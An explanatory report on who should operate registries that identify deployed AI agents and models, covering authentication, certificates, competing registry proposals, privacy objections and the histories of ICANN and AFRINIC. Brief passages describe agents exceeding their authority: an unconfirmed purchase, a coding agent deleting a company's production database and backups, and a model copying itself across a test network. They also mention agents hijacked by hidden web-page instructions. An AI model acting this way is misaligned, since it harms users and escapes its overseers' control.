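# Who should run the registries that identify deployed AI agents and models

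## What a registry of AI systems records and what its operator controls

A registry of AI systems is an authoritative list that links an identifier (a unique name or number) to facts about an AI model, service or agent and to someone responsible for it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, rather than only producing answers. The registry operator adds, changes and removes entries and decides who may read them. Governments, companies, industry groups and non-profits already run such lists or plan to.

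Most of the interest in identifying AI systems is recent, because until a few years ago hardly any of them did things that a stranger might need to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that agents can now make purchases, send emails and run code, and that after a harm investigators need to find out which system acted and under whose authority. According to the report, it was too early to tell whether the proposed technical schemes would work at scale. In July 2026 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's core protocols, joined a project to build a durable identity layer for agents, according to Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal registry of agents, argues that the technical standards for such identities are mature but that no widely trusted body issues the identities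 to agents.

### A wrong order

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent for the price of four office chairs, and the agent instead orders forty from a furniture shop's website with the customer's card. The customer disputes the charge, and two more odd orders come in the same afternoon. The shop's staff want to know what placed the orders, which company runs it, who sent it, and how to stop it.

*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, describes a purchase made by Operator, an agent from OpenAI, in February 2025. Fowler had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, of which $13.19 was for eggs and the rest for fees and a tip. OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation first. Fowler knew which agent was responsible because he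 had started it, but a shop usually starts with only a network address and a "user-agent string", a short text field that gives the name of the program behind a request.

That text field is often uninformative. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven agents had a stable user-agent string and address range, published by the developer, that a website could check. Six used strings resembling the Chrome browser's, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Amazon made a legal complaint about this against Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. According to Mondaq's summary, Amazon argued that it could not tell the agent's activity from a human customer's because the agent sent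 no identification.

### Four kinds of record

Of the records that could help the furniture shop, the most direct is an identifier for the agent itself. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, its developer and its deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as an identifier plus "attributes", which can be any information about the system, such as the deployer's name or a list of earlier incidents. An ID would let the shop refuse further orders from that agent and report it to the deployer, who can shut it down. Without one, the shop can still block an account or a network address, but the agent can move on to another shop.

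What an identifier refers to matters because a popular shopping assistant may run as a million copies at once, and only one of them may have gone wrong. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, addresses whether identical copies of a model are one agent or many. Some proposals would therefore number each instance, meaning a single running copy, such as one session for one user.

Registrations of models and services are coarser, with each entry covering a product. The entry names the provider and may add the product's purpose or safety tests. A regulator can use such a list to see which companies to supervise, but the list would be less useful to the shop. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so the model's entry would fit most of the agents that visit the site. Even an exact fingerprint of the model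 would not distinguish two agents from the same release, since they share it, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content or a model came from and how it was changed. It would matter in the chair dispute if the customer sent a photograph of a broken chair to support a refund and the shop wanted to know whether a camera or an image generator had produced it. Chan and colleagues distinguish provenance from identification. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching verifiable claims of origin to content, can include a pointer to an agent's ID, but such a claim is not itself an ID.

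People write incident reports after something has gone wrong. The egg purchase has an entry on the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, with a date and a one-line description, based on a single press report. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a longer entry about a coding agent that wiped a rental-management company's data and caused a 30-hour outage. It includes the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the product through which the company used it (Cursor), and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The furniture shop could use entries like these to find out whether other shops had met the same fault, provided that the agent is identified in the same way in the reports and in the shop's own logs.

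### Why a number alone proves nothing

If the chair order arrives with an agent number and the shop finds that number in a registry, three separate matters are involved: identification, authentication and authorisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats all three as foundations for managing agents.

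Identification is finding out which of many similar things this is. The shop did this by looking the number up. Authentication is verifying that the thing that sent the number is the one the number belongs to. The two are easily confused, and one of the definitions under NIST's *identification* glossary entry is nearly word for word what NIST elsewhere gives for authentication. Identification without authentication allows fraud, because anyone who has seen a number can copy it. Chan and colleagues compare this to ORCID numbers, which point to individual researchers. There is no reliable way to check a stranger's claim that a particular ORCID is theirs.

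The same weakness affects the "agent cards" already used in A2A, a protocol from Google for communication between agents. An agent's operator publishes its card, a small file with the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, observes that operators write these cards themselves and that a malicious operator can publish any card it likes. The survey also explains why the usual ways of verifying people do not work for agents. A person logs in with a fingerprint, a device or a remembered secret, all tied to one body that nobody can duplicate, but an agent has no such body and is easy to copy.

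Authorisation concerns what the agent may do. The shop might establish that a well-known assistant placed the order and still not know whether the customer had allowed it to buy forty chairs. Conversely, Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a shop can confirm that an agent has permission to spend up to a limit without learning who gave the permission. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the principal's name is often the most sensitive fact in the transaction.

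Google's Agent Payments Protocol records authorisation in signed "mandates". An intent mandate holds the user's instructions, such as a price limit, and a cart mandate confirms the particular purchase, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Retailers can also settle the question by contract. Target's terms treat any order from its AI shopping assistant as authorised by the customer, including mistaken ones, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). In the United States, a Senate bill of July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Fortune (2026), such standards have to deal with purchases that run through several companies' systems, where each company can verify only the part it sees.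 NIST's first project will not cover the furniture shop's case, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

### Signatures, domain names, certificates and logs

The web has had the authentication problem for decades, and most proposals for agents borrow its tools.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign an order, the signer's software condenses it into a short digest and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The shop's software makes its own digest of the order it received and uses the public key to check that digest against the signature. The check fails if even one character of the order has changed. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023),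 anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Someone who copies an agent's number therefore can't impersonate it without also stealing its private key. The shop still has to learn whose public key it is using.

The key can be attached to a name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. A non-profit called ICANN coordinates the hierarchy of names. Each name has one holder at a time, and that holder can publish records under it, so an outsider can test whether someone controls the name.

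A certificate binds a domain name to a public key. The organisation that checks who controls the name and signs the certificate is a certificate authority. One of them, a non-profit service, describes its automated procedure in Let's Encrypt's *How It Works*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The website owner's software creates a key pair and asks for a certificate for example.com.
2. The authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the name could meet, such as placing a file at a given location on the site.
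3. The authority checks the result from several points on the network at once, which makes it much harder for an attacker to fake the answer by diverting traffic.
4. The authority signs a certificate containing the name and the public key.

A visitor's browser then checks the signature and those above it until it reaches a signer on its trust list, the list of signers whose signatures it accepts as valid. The browser's maker decides who is on that list.

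A certificate authority that makes a mistake or is compromised by an attacker can issue a certificate for example.com to the wrong party, and the real owner might never find out. A transparency log helps expose such certificates by keeping a public record that can only be added to and in which later tampering can be detected. According to the Certificate Transparency project, the log's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every certificate, then combines and hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one value remains, which the log operator signs. Altering or deleting any old entry would change that final value, and independent monitors watch for such changes. Chrome and Safari enforce the system by requiring signed receipts from at least two logs. The logs let the owner of the name discover a false certificate but do not prevent one from being issued. The project has counted more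 than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013.

In the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT Agent used any of this machinery for its own requests. It attaches a signature that a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. A furniture shop that received such a request could be confident of where it came from, but would know no more about the forty chairs.

### What the operator decides

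Behind each of these tools stands somebody who keeps a list, and that body has five main powers.

Admission is the power to decide who may have an entry. Checking determines how far an entry can be trusted. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain name but not whether the applicant is honest, and nobody checks an agent card. Removal depends on others consulting the registry. When an authority revokes a certificate, it publishes the revocation on a list, and the revocation works because browsers consult that list. Removing a faulty agent from a registry would likewise leave the software running, and only shops that look the agent up would turn it away. The deployer would still be responsible for switching it off.

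Of the operator's powers, access to the data affects ordinary people most directly. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline, the clinic and the recruiter all receive the same agent number, they can link these facts. Chan and colleagues suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see some information, such as the user's legal identity. They also warn that attackers could steal a deployer's table linking IDs to accounts, and that an overreaching government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

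Fees determine who can afford to take part. Before Let's Encrypt, a website owner who wanted a certificate had to work through obscure software, prove control of the domain name by hand and pay a certificate authority. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by the service's founders, describes this as burdensome for smaller sites. They made certificates free and automated the process.

Who holds these powers varies widely. Estonia's government plans to extend its existing system of digital identity and delegated authority to agents, a plan that *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) calls modest. At the other extreme, a user's software generates decentralised identifiers cryptographically, which makes them unique without a central provider.

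| Type of operator | Example | Whom the operator answers to |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Estonia's planned register of agent codes | The government and the courts |
| Company | OpenAI, publishing the key for its own agent | Owners and customers |
| Industry consortium | The coalition behind C2PA | Member companies |
| Non-profit | Let's Encrypt; the AI Incident Database | A board and, in practice, funders |
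| Treaty-like body | The OECD, with its incident monitor | Member governments |
| Shared ledger without a single operator | Decentralised identifiers recorded on a blockchain | Nobody in particular |

The last row needs some caution because browser makers decide which certificate logs to trust, even though different organisations in different countries run the logs and none of them owns them all. A log that the browser makers drop is of little use. Mixed forms are also possible. *Law at the Speed of AI*, for example, proposes an independent registry whose operator would owe duties to a court or regulator.

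Any of these operators can fail through capture, which means the registry serves its operator, its funder or a dominant member instead of the people who rely on it. A payment company that ran the registry of shopping agents might list its own agent at once and leave its rivals' applications waiting. Another risk is fragmentation, where several registries do not recognise or cannot read one another's entries. The US government already faces this risk because it has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, as the official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

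Six questions bring out how one registry differs from another:

- What does it cover: models, services, agents, single instances, content or incidents?
- Who checks the entries, and what do they check?
- Who can read them?
- Who can remove them, and can the person removed appeal?
- Who pays?
- What happens to those who do not register?

The consequences for an unregistered system can range from none to exclusion from a market. Chan and colleagues recommend a middle course for agents without IDs, in which a service may limit how many requests they make but should still let them in. They are partly worried about people who run an agent on their own computer, with no company to issue it an ID. A strict rule would shut these people out or force them to use a deployer.

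## Proposals to give every running AI system an identifier

The 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes that deployers give each running copy of an AI system its own identifier. Later proposals keep much of this design but differ on who should hold the records behind the identifiers. Some leave the job to private companies, while others assign it to an independent registrar who answers to a court or regulator.

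### Why each running copy gets its own number

Chan and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft. The tail number of a particular Boeing 747 can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history, as well as facts about 747s in general. An AI model's name gives access only to facts about the model in general.

Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one with text hidden in a web page, or one malfunctioned. According to *AI Identity*, even the same prompt can produce materially different actions on successive runs, so behaviour cannot serve as an identity.

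Existing labels are too coarse to identify a single running AI system. An API token, the password-like string that a program sends to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only within that service. A user account covers everything one person runs. A system card, a developer's description of a model's tests and limits, covers every copy of that model.

The suggested identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. If the deployer replaces the underlying model, the system part should change. ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would therefore count as a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

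### What an ID contains and who can read it

The attributes attached to the identifier could cover the instance's behaviour (such as earlier incidents), its properties (such as safety test results), its context (such as the deployer's instructions and any stored memory) and its relationships with other instances. They can be as narrow as the incidents of a single session or as broad as every incident involving hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that started this one or that it started.

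Anyone who deals with the instance directly, including the user, the website and other agents, would receive its ID. Auditors and regulators would get it later, from one of those parties or from stored records. Some attributes are hard to share safely. A system's instructions may contain private details about the user, but they may also contain a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training), which a website would want to know about. The issuer could disclose only the relevant fact, but it can do little to stop recipients from passing on any sensitive information they receive.

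### How a recipient could check an ID

An attacker could interfere with an ID in several ways, each with a known defence. Ordinary web encryption prevents anyone from altering the ID in transit. If an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer, the recipient can detect the forgery because it lacks the deployer's digital signature. To prevent an attacker from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to another agent, the deployer can cryptographically bind the ID to each of the instance's outputs, much as C2PA binds claims about origin to a photograph.

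These measures show who wrote an ID and which outputs it belongs to, but not whether the issuer deserves trust or the attributes are accurate. The paper leaves both questions aside. Accuracy was already a problem by April 2024, when OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A correctly signed ID could therefore have led to an outdated document.

A failure of the checks could also harm innocent people. If an attacker's agent posed as someone else's, the victim might be accused of fraud and lack the expertise to show what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

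### An example with sub-agents and copies

One of the paper's scenarios involves a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. With IDs in place, an investigation would go as follows:

1. The deployer issues an ID to the user's agent when it starts.
2. The agent starts several sub-agents, some of them with other deployers, and directs each one to make calls. Each sub-agent's ID names its deployer and links back to the original agent.
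3. The phone company receives these IDs and stores them in its call records.
4. Victims complain to the phone company, which notifies the police. The police take the IDs to the sub-agents' deployers, with a warrant if they need one.
5. The links lead from the sub-agents to the original agent, and its deployer's logs lead to the user.

Without the links, the police would start with a few apparently unrelated sessions at different companies. They could still ask internet providers to trace the network addresses, if the phone company had recorded them. Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might save the police time in this case without letting them do anything they couldn't do before.

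The scammer could also copy a successful agent instead of starting new ones. Some products let a user regenerate an answer. If a product also let the user continue from both versions, it would create two agents with a shared past. Chan and colleagues suggest the following rules for such cases.

| What the user does | Which ID applies |
|---|---|
| Opens a new session | A new one |
| Reloads a saved session | The old one, since earlier incidents and context still matter |
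| Regenerates an answer and continues both versions | A new one for each branch, linked to the original |
| Combines several instances into one system | A new one, linked to the IDs of the parts |
| Trains the model further on other data | A new system part, linked to the original system |

A careful scammer can get around these rules. Pasting an old conversation into a new session reproduces the agent without linking the two sessions. A program on the scammer's own computer could combine answers from two companies' models, and neither company would detect the combined agent. The scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or run a freely available model at home. The phone company could respond by refusing to connect any agent without an ID, and the scheme relies on this kind of pressure.

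### Why anyone would present an ID

The owner of a misbehaving agent gains nothing by identifying it, so demand for IDs has to come from the parties that deal with agents, and from many of them at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* contrasts IDs, which are useful only if others recognise them, with tools for undoing an agent's mistakes, which help even if few people adopt them.

Chan and colleagues see several sources of pressure to adopt IDs. Governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions and could extend them to agents. Online services could offer agents a dedicated connection that works better than clicking through web pages, and require an ID to use it. Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents, and personal assistants could reject them automatically. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, is the precedent. It became normal without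 a central enforcer because browser and search engine companies pushed websites to adopt it.

The paper favours limited trials of IDs for the activities in which an agent can do the most damage, such as making large payments and contacting people by phone or message. It does not recommend requiring IDs everywhere.

### Pseudonyms for the people behind agents

Numbering each session does not establish who is responsible for it. A two-day workshop in August 2026 brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry to work on this and related problems. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design in the newsletter AI Frontiers. One of their examples is a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators eventually traced it to OpenAI, but a malicious operator could make an attack harder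 to trace.

Under the workshop design, an agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal and gives it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Hadfield and colleagues liken this to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets an authorised person find the driver. In web login standards, "pairwise" means each website receives a different number for the same person, so two websites cannot match their records. For agents, this would help prevent an airline, a clinic and a recruiter from linking one person's errands through a shared agent number.

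The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. The standard fields would list the models and suppliers behind it, the principal's identity, what the agent may do, and who approved those permissions. Other fields would depend on the industry. A shop could ignore the registry, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular fields if the agent permits it. The furniture shop might accept a valid identifier for an order of four chairs but ask to see the authorisation for an order of forty.

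The registry can lift the pseudonym because it holds the link between the number and the person. The principal can also agree to disclosure. The design is less clear about what happens when the principal objects. In one passage, counterparties and third parties trace the person by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". In another, a neutral escrow holder could hold the sensitive data, including the link, and release it only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm. These arrangements protect people very differently. If the registry could grant requests at its own discretion, a stalker posing as a shop might learn a customer's name without a judge reviewing the request.

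Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new legislation or government body. Courts can already order companies to produce records, so the escrow could rely on that power. But a voluntary registry's duty to refuse an informal request would depend on its contracts and on general privacy law, which varies by country.

Separate numbers for each counterparty also make it easier for one person to pose as many. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The report recommends that other parties be able to see when several agents belong to the same principal. A pairwise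 registry could disclose this without naming the principal, but it would have to compare identities across counterparties, and the disclosures would reveal some of the links that the pseudonyms are meant to hide.

Copying also makes agents harder to identify. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system must track an agent's ancestry when it splits, is cloned or merges with another, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain how a registry would do this.

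### The case for private operators

*What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that private actors will provide most ID systems because it is in their interest. Alan Chan, who was also lead author of *IDs for AI Systems*, wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

According to this argument, customers are more likely to buy an agent if they can control it and if other people's systems will interact with it, so companies that sell agents have good reasons to build spending limits, undo functions and common protocols. Website owners want to keep out spam and attacks, but they also want sales, so they have a reason to identify agents and admit the useful ones. Existing internet standards bodies could supply the common rules.

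Chan expects weaker incentives where the danger is systemic. If many businesses used the same company's agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack all of these agents together by hiding instructions on a supplier's website. To guard against this, companies might have to pool data about their agents' behaviour and agree on an emergency stop. Businesses are unlikely to choose an agent for these protections, and competitors may be reluctant to share information. Finance had the same problem. The United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the crisis of 2008, and its securities regulator standardised automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987.

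For identity, Chan finds one task that clearly needs government. A business may want its agent to present an official ID to a supplier, and the supplier can check it only if the government provides the means, such as a public key. Otherwise governments should watch for three problems:

- **Security.** Companies may underinvest because buyers rarely notice good security, although private firms did champion HTTPS and have reputations to protect.
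- **Neutrality.** An operator could give its own or its partners' agents faster service, or quietly exempt them from checks.
- **Interoperability.** An operator could lock users in by making its identities useless elsewhere, much as a business cannot move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp.

If monitoring revealed serious failures, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up trusted institutions. Chan does not think the evidence justifies such steps yet. Governments may lack the technical skill to build the systems, and people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance or censorship.

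The argument is strongest for IDs that help an honest agent get service, because both the agent's seller and the website benefit. An ID that helps the police after a scam is worth less to the company that issues it. A privately run registry may therefore be good at admitting customers but poor at tracing harm, even though the two uses need much the same records.

Events so far give the argument mixed support. Cloud, network and payment companies have begun to build registries for agents, as Chan would expect. But *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have started to block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there were no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer had authorised or deciding who was liable. A bank can protect itself on its own by refusing every agent, while admitting good agents requires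 cooperation, which takes longer.

Reid and colleagues identify a more lasting gap. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues see a need for an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority, but find that no single party has the standing or the funding model to create one. They suggest a government-funded standards body and note that none has taken on the task. A private solution is still possible, since Let's Encrypt is itself a private non-profit, but ordinary commercial incentives are unlikely to be enough.

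Doing without an operator makes it difficult to establish trust and to cancel credentials. People can generate decentralised identifiers for themselves, but a stranger still needs some outside reason to trust one. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, observes that this need brings back the central authorities that such identifiers were supposed to avoid. Reid and colleagues explain that there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid unless some central provider stays in contact with them. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which suits a short task better than an agent that runs for months.

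### The case for a registrar who answers to a court

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes making the registry part of the legal system. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture treats an agent as a registered object, somewhat like a vehicle or a ship, and ties it to an identified person or company. Digital legal documents attached to the registry entry state what the agent may do. Software running beside the agent checks each legally significant act against those documents, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a responsible person. For example, an agent limited to ordering ten chairs could not order forty without approval.

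The public registry would record only an agent's registration and later changes in its ownership or legal status. Anyone could search it by agent, but not by a person's name. Detailed records of the agent's actions would stay in private systems open only to the parties involved.

Each copy or sub-agent would get its own entry when it is created, listed under the agent that created it. None could have wider permissions than its creator. The owner would decide in advance how many copies an agent may make and for what purpose, because agents would multiply too fast for anyone to review each one. Cancelling the original agent's authority would also cancel that of all its descendants.

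The paper objects to AI companies owning or running this system, on the principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. It cites land and company registers, whose rules are generally stable and change to benefit all users rather than the operator's business. The operator would owe a court or regulator duties of independence, accurate record-keeping and confidentiality. A government could run the registry or accredit an independent body to do so.

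On this last point, the proposal resembles Chan's in that a private organisation could do the work under either. They differ on supervision and compulsion. Chan would have governments monitor private systems and step in if they fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* would impose the operator's duties from the start and make registration a condition of significant economic activity. It argues against delay because the number of unregistered agents keeps growing, and an agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

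The system's benefits are still hypothetical. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way, but the authors have not yet reported quantitative results. They call their statements about preventing particular failures design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks, including attacks by a dishonest operator of the private record systems. They have also not decided whether the registrar must be independent of the companies that run those systems.

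Independence from AI companies would not remove the risk of capture either. The registry depends on two open protocols that the company Nooriam developed and currently stewards. A government could replace the registry software, but it would still rely on Nooriam to specify the protocols and to test and certify products that use them. The authors suggest that an independent standards body could eventually take over this role, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did with Netscape's encryption protocol. Until then, even a registrar legally required to be independent would depend on a single supplier.

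The registry also works only where people consult it. The proposal cites an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivial. Nobody would register such copies. Registered businesses could refuse to sell them computing power or data, but could not stop them from running on stolen machines. The proposal acknowledges that the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register, which helps to explain why it calls for compulsory registration. The strongest objection to such schemes also starts from this dependence on participation.

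### The surveillance objection

If every agent must carry an identifier that can be traced to a person, the records behind those identifiers could show what that person buys, whom they contact, where they travel and what illnesses they ask about. One assistant may handle all of this, so its history could reveal more than the records of any single website.

Removing the name helps only partly, because Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities can be enough to identify its user. Once IDs exist, services may also press for more information, for instance because certain patterns of activity seem to be associated with fraud. Users could then be ranked, and some could unfairly lose access to services. Businesses, political groups and governments could target particular agents to influence the people who depend on them. Safety checks can also be intrusive. In one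 of the paper's scenarios, an auditor reads an agent's entire interaction history before certifying that nobody has hijacked it.

Defenders of IDs reply that an AI system can be identified without making its principal's name public. Hadfield and colleagues would limit the data collected, set clear rules for its use and hide the principal behind a pseudonym, while *Law at the Speed of AI* keeps names out of the public record. These measures protect principals from shops, advertisers and curious strangers, but less so from a state, which can order the registry or the escrow holder to reveal who is behind an ID. "Due process of law" protects people only where courts are independent, because a registrar who answers to a government-controlled court also answers to the government.

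A further reply is that much of this information already exists. Deployers keep accounts and logs, and in the scam example the police might have found the caller through internet providers, but the search would have been slow and required requests to several companies. IDs would make it quicker to connect a person's activities across services, which is equally useful for catching a scammer and tracking a dissident. Better encryption cannot remove this conflict, because investigators and censors want to make the same connections.

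The scope of the obligation matters more. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they propose that the requirements for agents also depend on the risk. Registration could instead cover only the agents of businesses and governments, but this would miss a scammer who uses a personal agent. Even a voluntary scheme could become hard to avoid. Chan and colleagues think agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with one another, which would put anyone who declined to take part at a severe disadvantage. People who don't use agents might also have to prove more often that they are human.

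A universal requirement would also fall most heavily on people who obey it, because someone planning a crime can run an unregistered agent or borrow another person's ID. A bank or phone company can refuse an agent that has no ID, so requiring one there has some effect even on people who would never register voluntarily. The case for requiring identification is therefore much stronger for opening an account or placing thousands of calls than for every session a person starts at home.

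## How three older registries were run: domain names, company codes and software flaws

The proposals for agent registries differ on how far to trust private operators and how much power courts and governments should have over them. Three older registries have already tried several of the possible answers. The domain name system dates from the 1980s, the standard list of software flaws from 1999, and the international system of company codes from the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Non-profit organisations coordinate all three, but they have different sources of funding, and different bodies can overrule them.

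### ICANN and the end of US stewardship

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit company founded in California in 1998. It manages the root zone, a short file that lists who runs each domain ending, such as .com or .org. For most endings, ICANN has a contract with a registry operator, which keeps the list of names under that ending. Registrars sell these names to the public. The buyer pays the registrar, the registrar pays the registry operator, and both companies pay ICANN a small fee. These fees make up most of ICANN's income of roughly $150 million a year. No single government can therefore close ICANN by withholding a grant, but ICANN depends on money from the companies it supervises.

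Until 2016 ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department approved each change to the zone and could, in principle, have given the work to someone else. It rarely interfered, but other governments objected to one country having this authority, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up the role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Four US states sued to stop the handover. A federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

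ICANN's new bylaws replaced the department with an "Empowered Community" of five groups. They represent the regional address registries, the operators of country endings such as .ke, businesses and others with an interest in generic endings, ordinary internet users, and governments. Acting together, they can reject a budget or remove the whole board, and they can go to court in California if the board ignores them. They have never removed the board. Someone harmed by a decision that breaks the bylaws can also take ICANN to an independent panel of arbitrators.

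These are real checks, but they differ in kind from the one they replaced. The US government was outside ICANN and could take its job away, while the Empowered Community consists of ICANN's own participants, some of whom hold contracts with it.

### The attempted sale of .org

Three years later, the planned sale of the .org registry was a hard test of the new arrangement. Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, has run .org since 2003. Its parent is the Internet Society, a charity that depends on the registry's surplus for most of its income. In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and dropped a 10% annual limit on price rises, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. In November the Internet Society announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

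The Internet Society argued that an endowment of that size would give it a steadier income than one registry could. Ethos promised to limit price rises for eight years and to set up a council to protect free expression. Charities and campaign groups replied that the owner of .org would have captive customers. The holder of a .org name can switch to another registrar within days, but every registrar has to buy .org names from the same registry. To leave that registry, a charity would have to give up the address its donors know.

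ICANN could stop the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. For months ICANN seemed unsure whether to do so. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged it to refuse consent, and two weeks later its board did. The board objected to replacing a non-profit that had a public mission with a company answerable to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on.

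The outcome depended on a consent clause and on a public official whom ICANN could not easily ignore. Internal appeal was a much weaker check. The registrar Namecheap had challenged the removal of the price limits before ICANN's review panel, which found in December 2022 that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness. The ruling came three and a half years after the decision and did not restore the limits.

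### AFRINIC

ICANN also coordinates the numerical addresses that domain names point to. It gives large blocks of them to five regional registries, which allocate them to networks in their regions and record who holds them. The older address format, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central stock ran out in 2011. Networks now buy and sell addresses that earlier holders received for little more than a membership fee.

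AFRINIC, the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, still had addresses to give out after that. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, a commentary on the dispute, reports that AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 of them to a Seychelles company, Cloud Innovation, in four blocks starting in July 2013. At $20 each, within the range of recent sales, they would be worth about $126 million. Another commentary, CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*, links the company to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses that measurements found outside the continent. The dispute began over whether the rules allowed such use. Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) warns that many of the proposed reforms would revive that dispute.

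In 2021 AFRINIC revoked Cloud Innovation's membership and moved to take back the addresses. The company went to the Supreme Court of Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based. Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023) reports that Cloud Innovation recovered its membership and addresses and had up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* dates the freeze from July to October 2021 and lists 59 cases between June 2020 and October 2023, more than half of them brought by Cloud Innovation. In one, the company sought $1.8 billion in compensation, nearly 300 times AFRINIC's revenue in 2025. In another, it tried to seize all 6.9 million of the registry's unused addresses. A judge rejected that request within days, and many other applications failed or were withdrawn, but AFRINIC had to answer each of them.

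By 2022 AFRINIC had no functioning board, and in September 2023 the court put it under a receiver, an official who runs a company on the court's behalf. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research project based partly on interviews, explains that a single customer could have this effect because of AFRINIC's legal status. The registry serves a continent, but it is an ordinary Mauritian company without the immunity of an international organisation.

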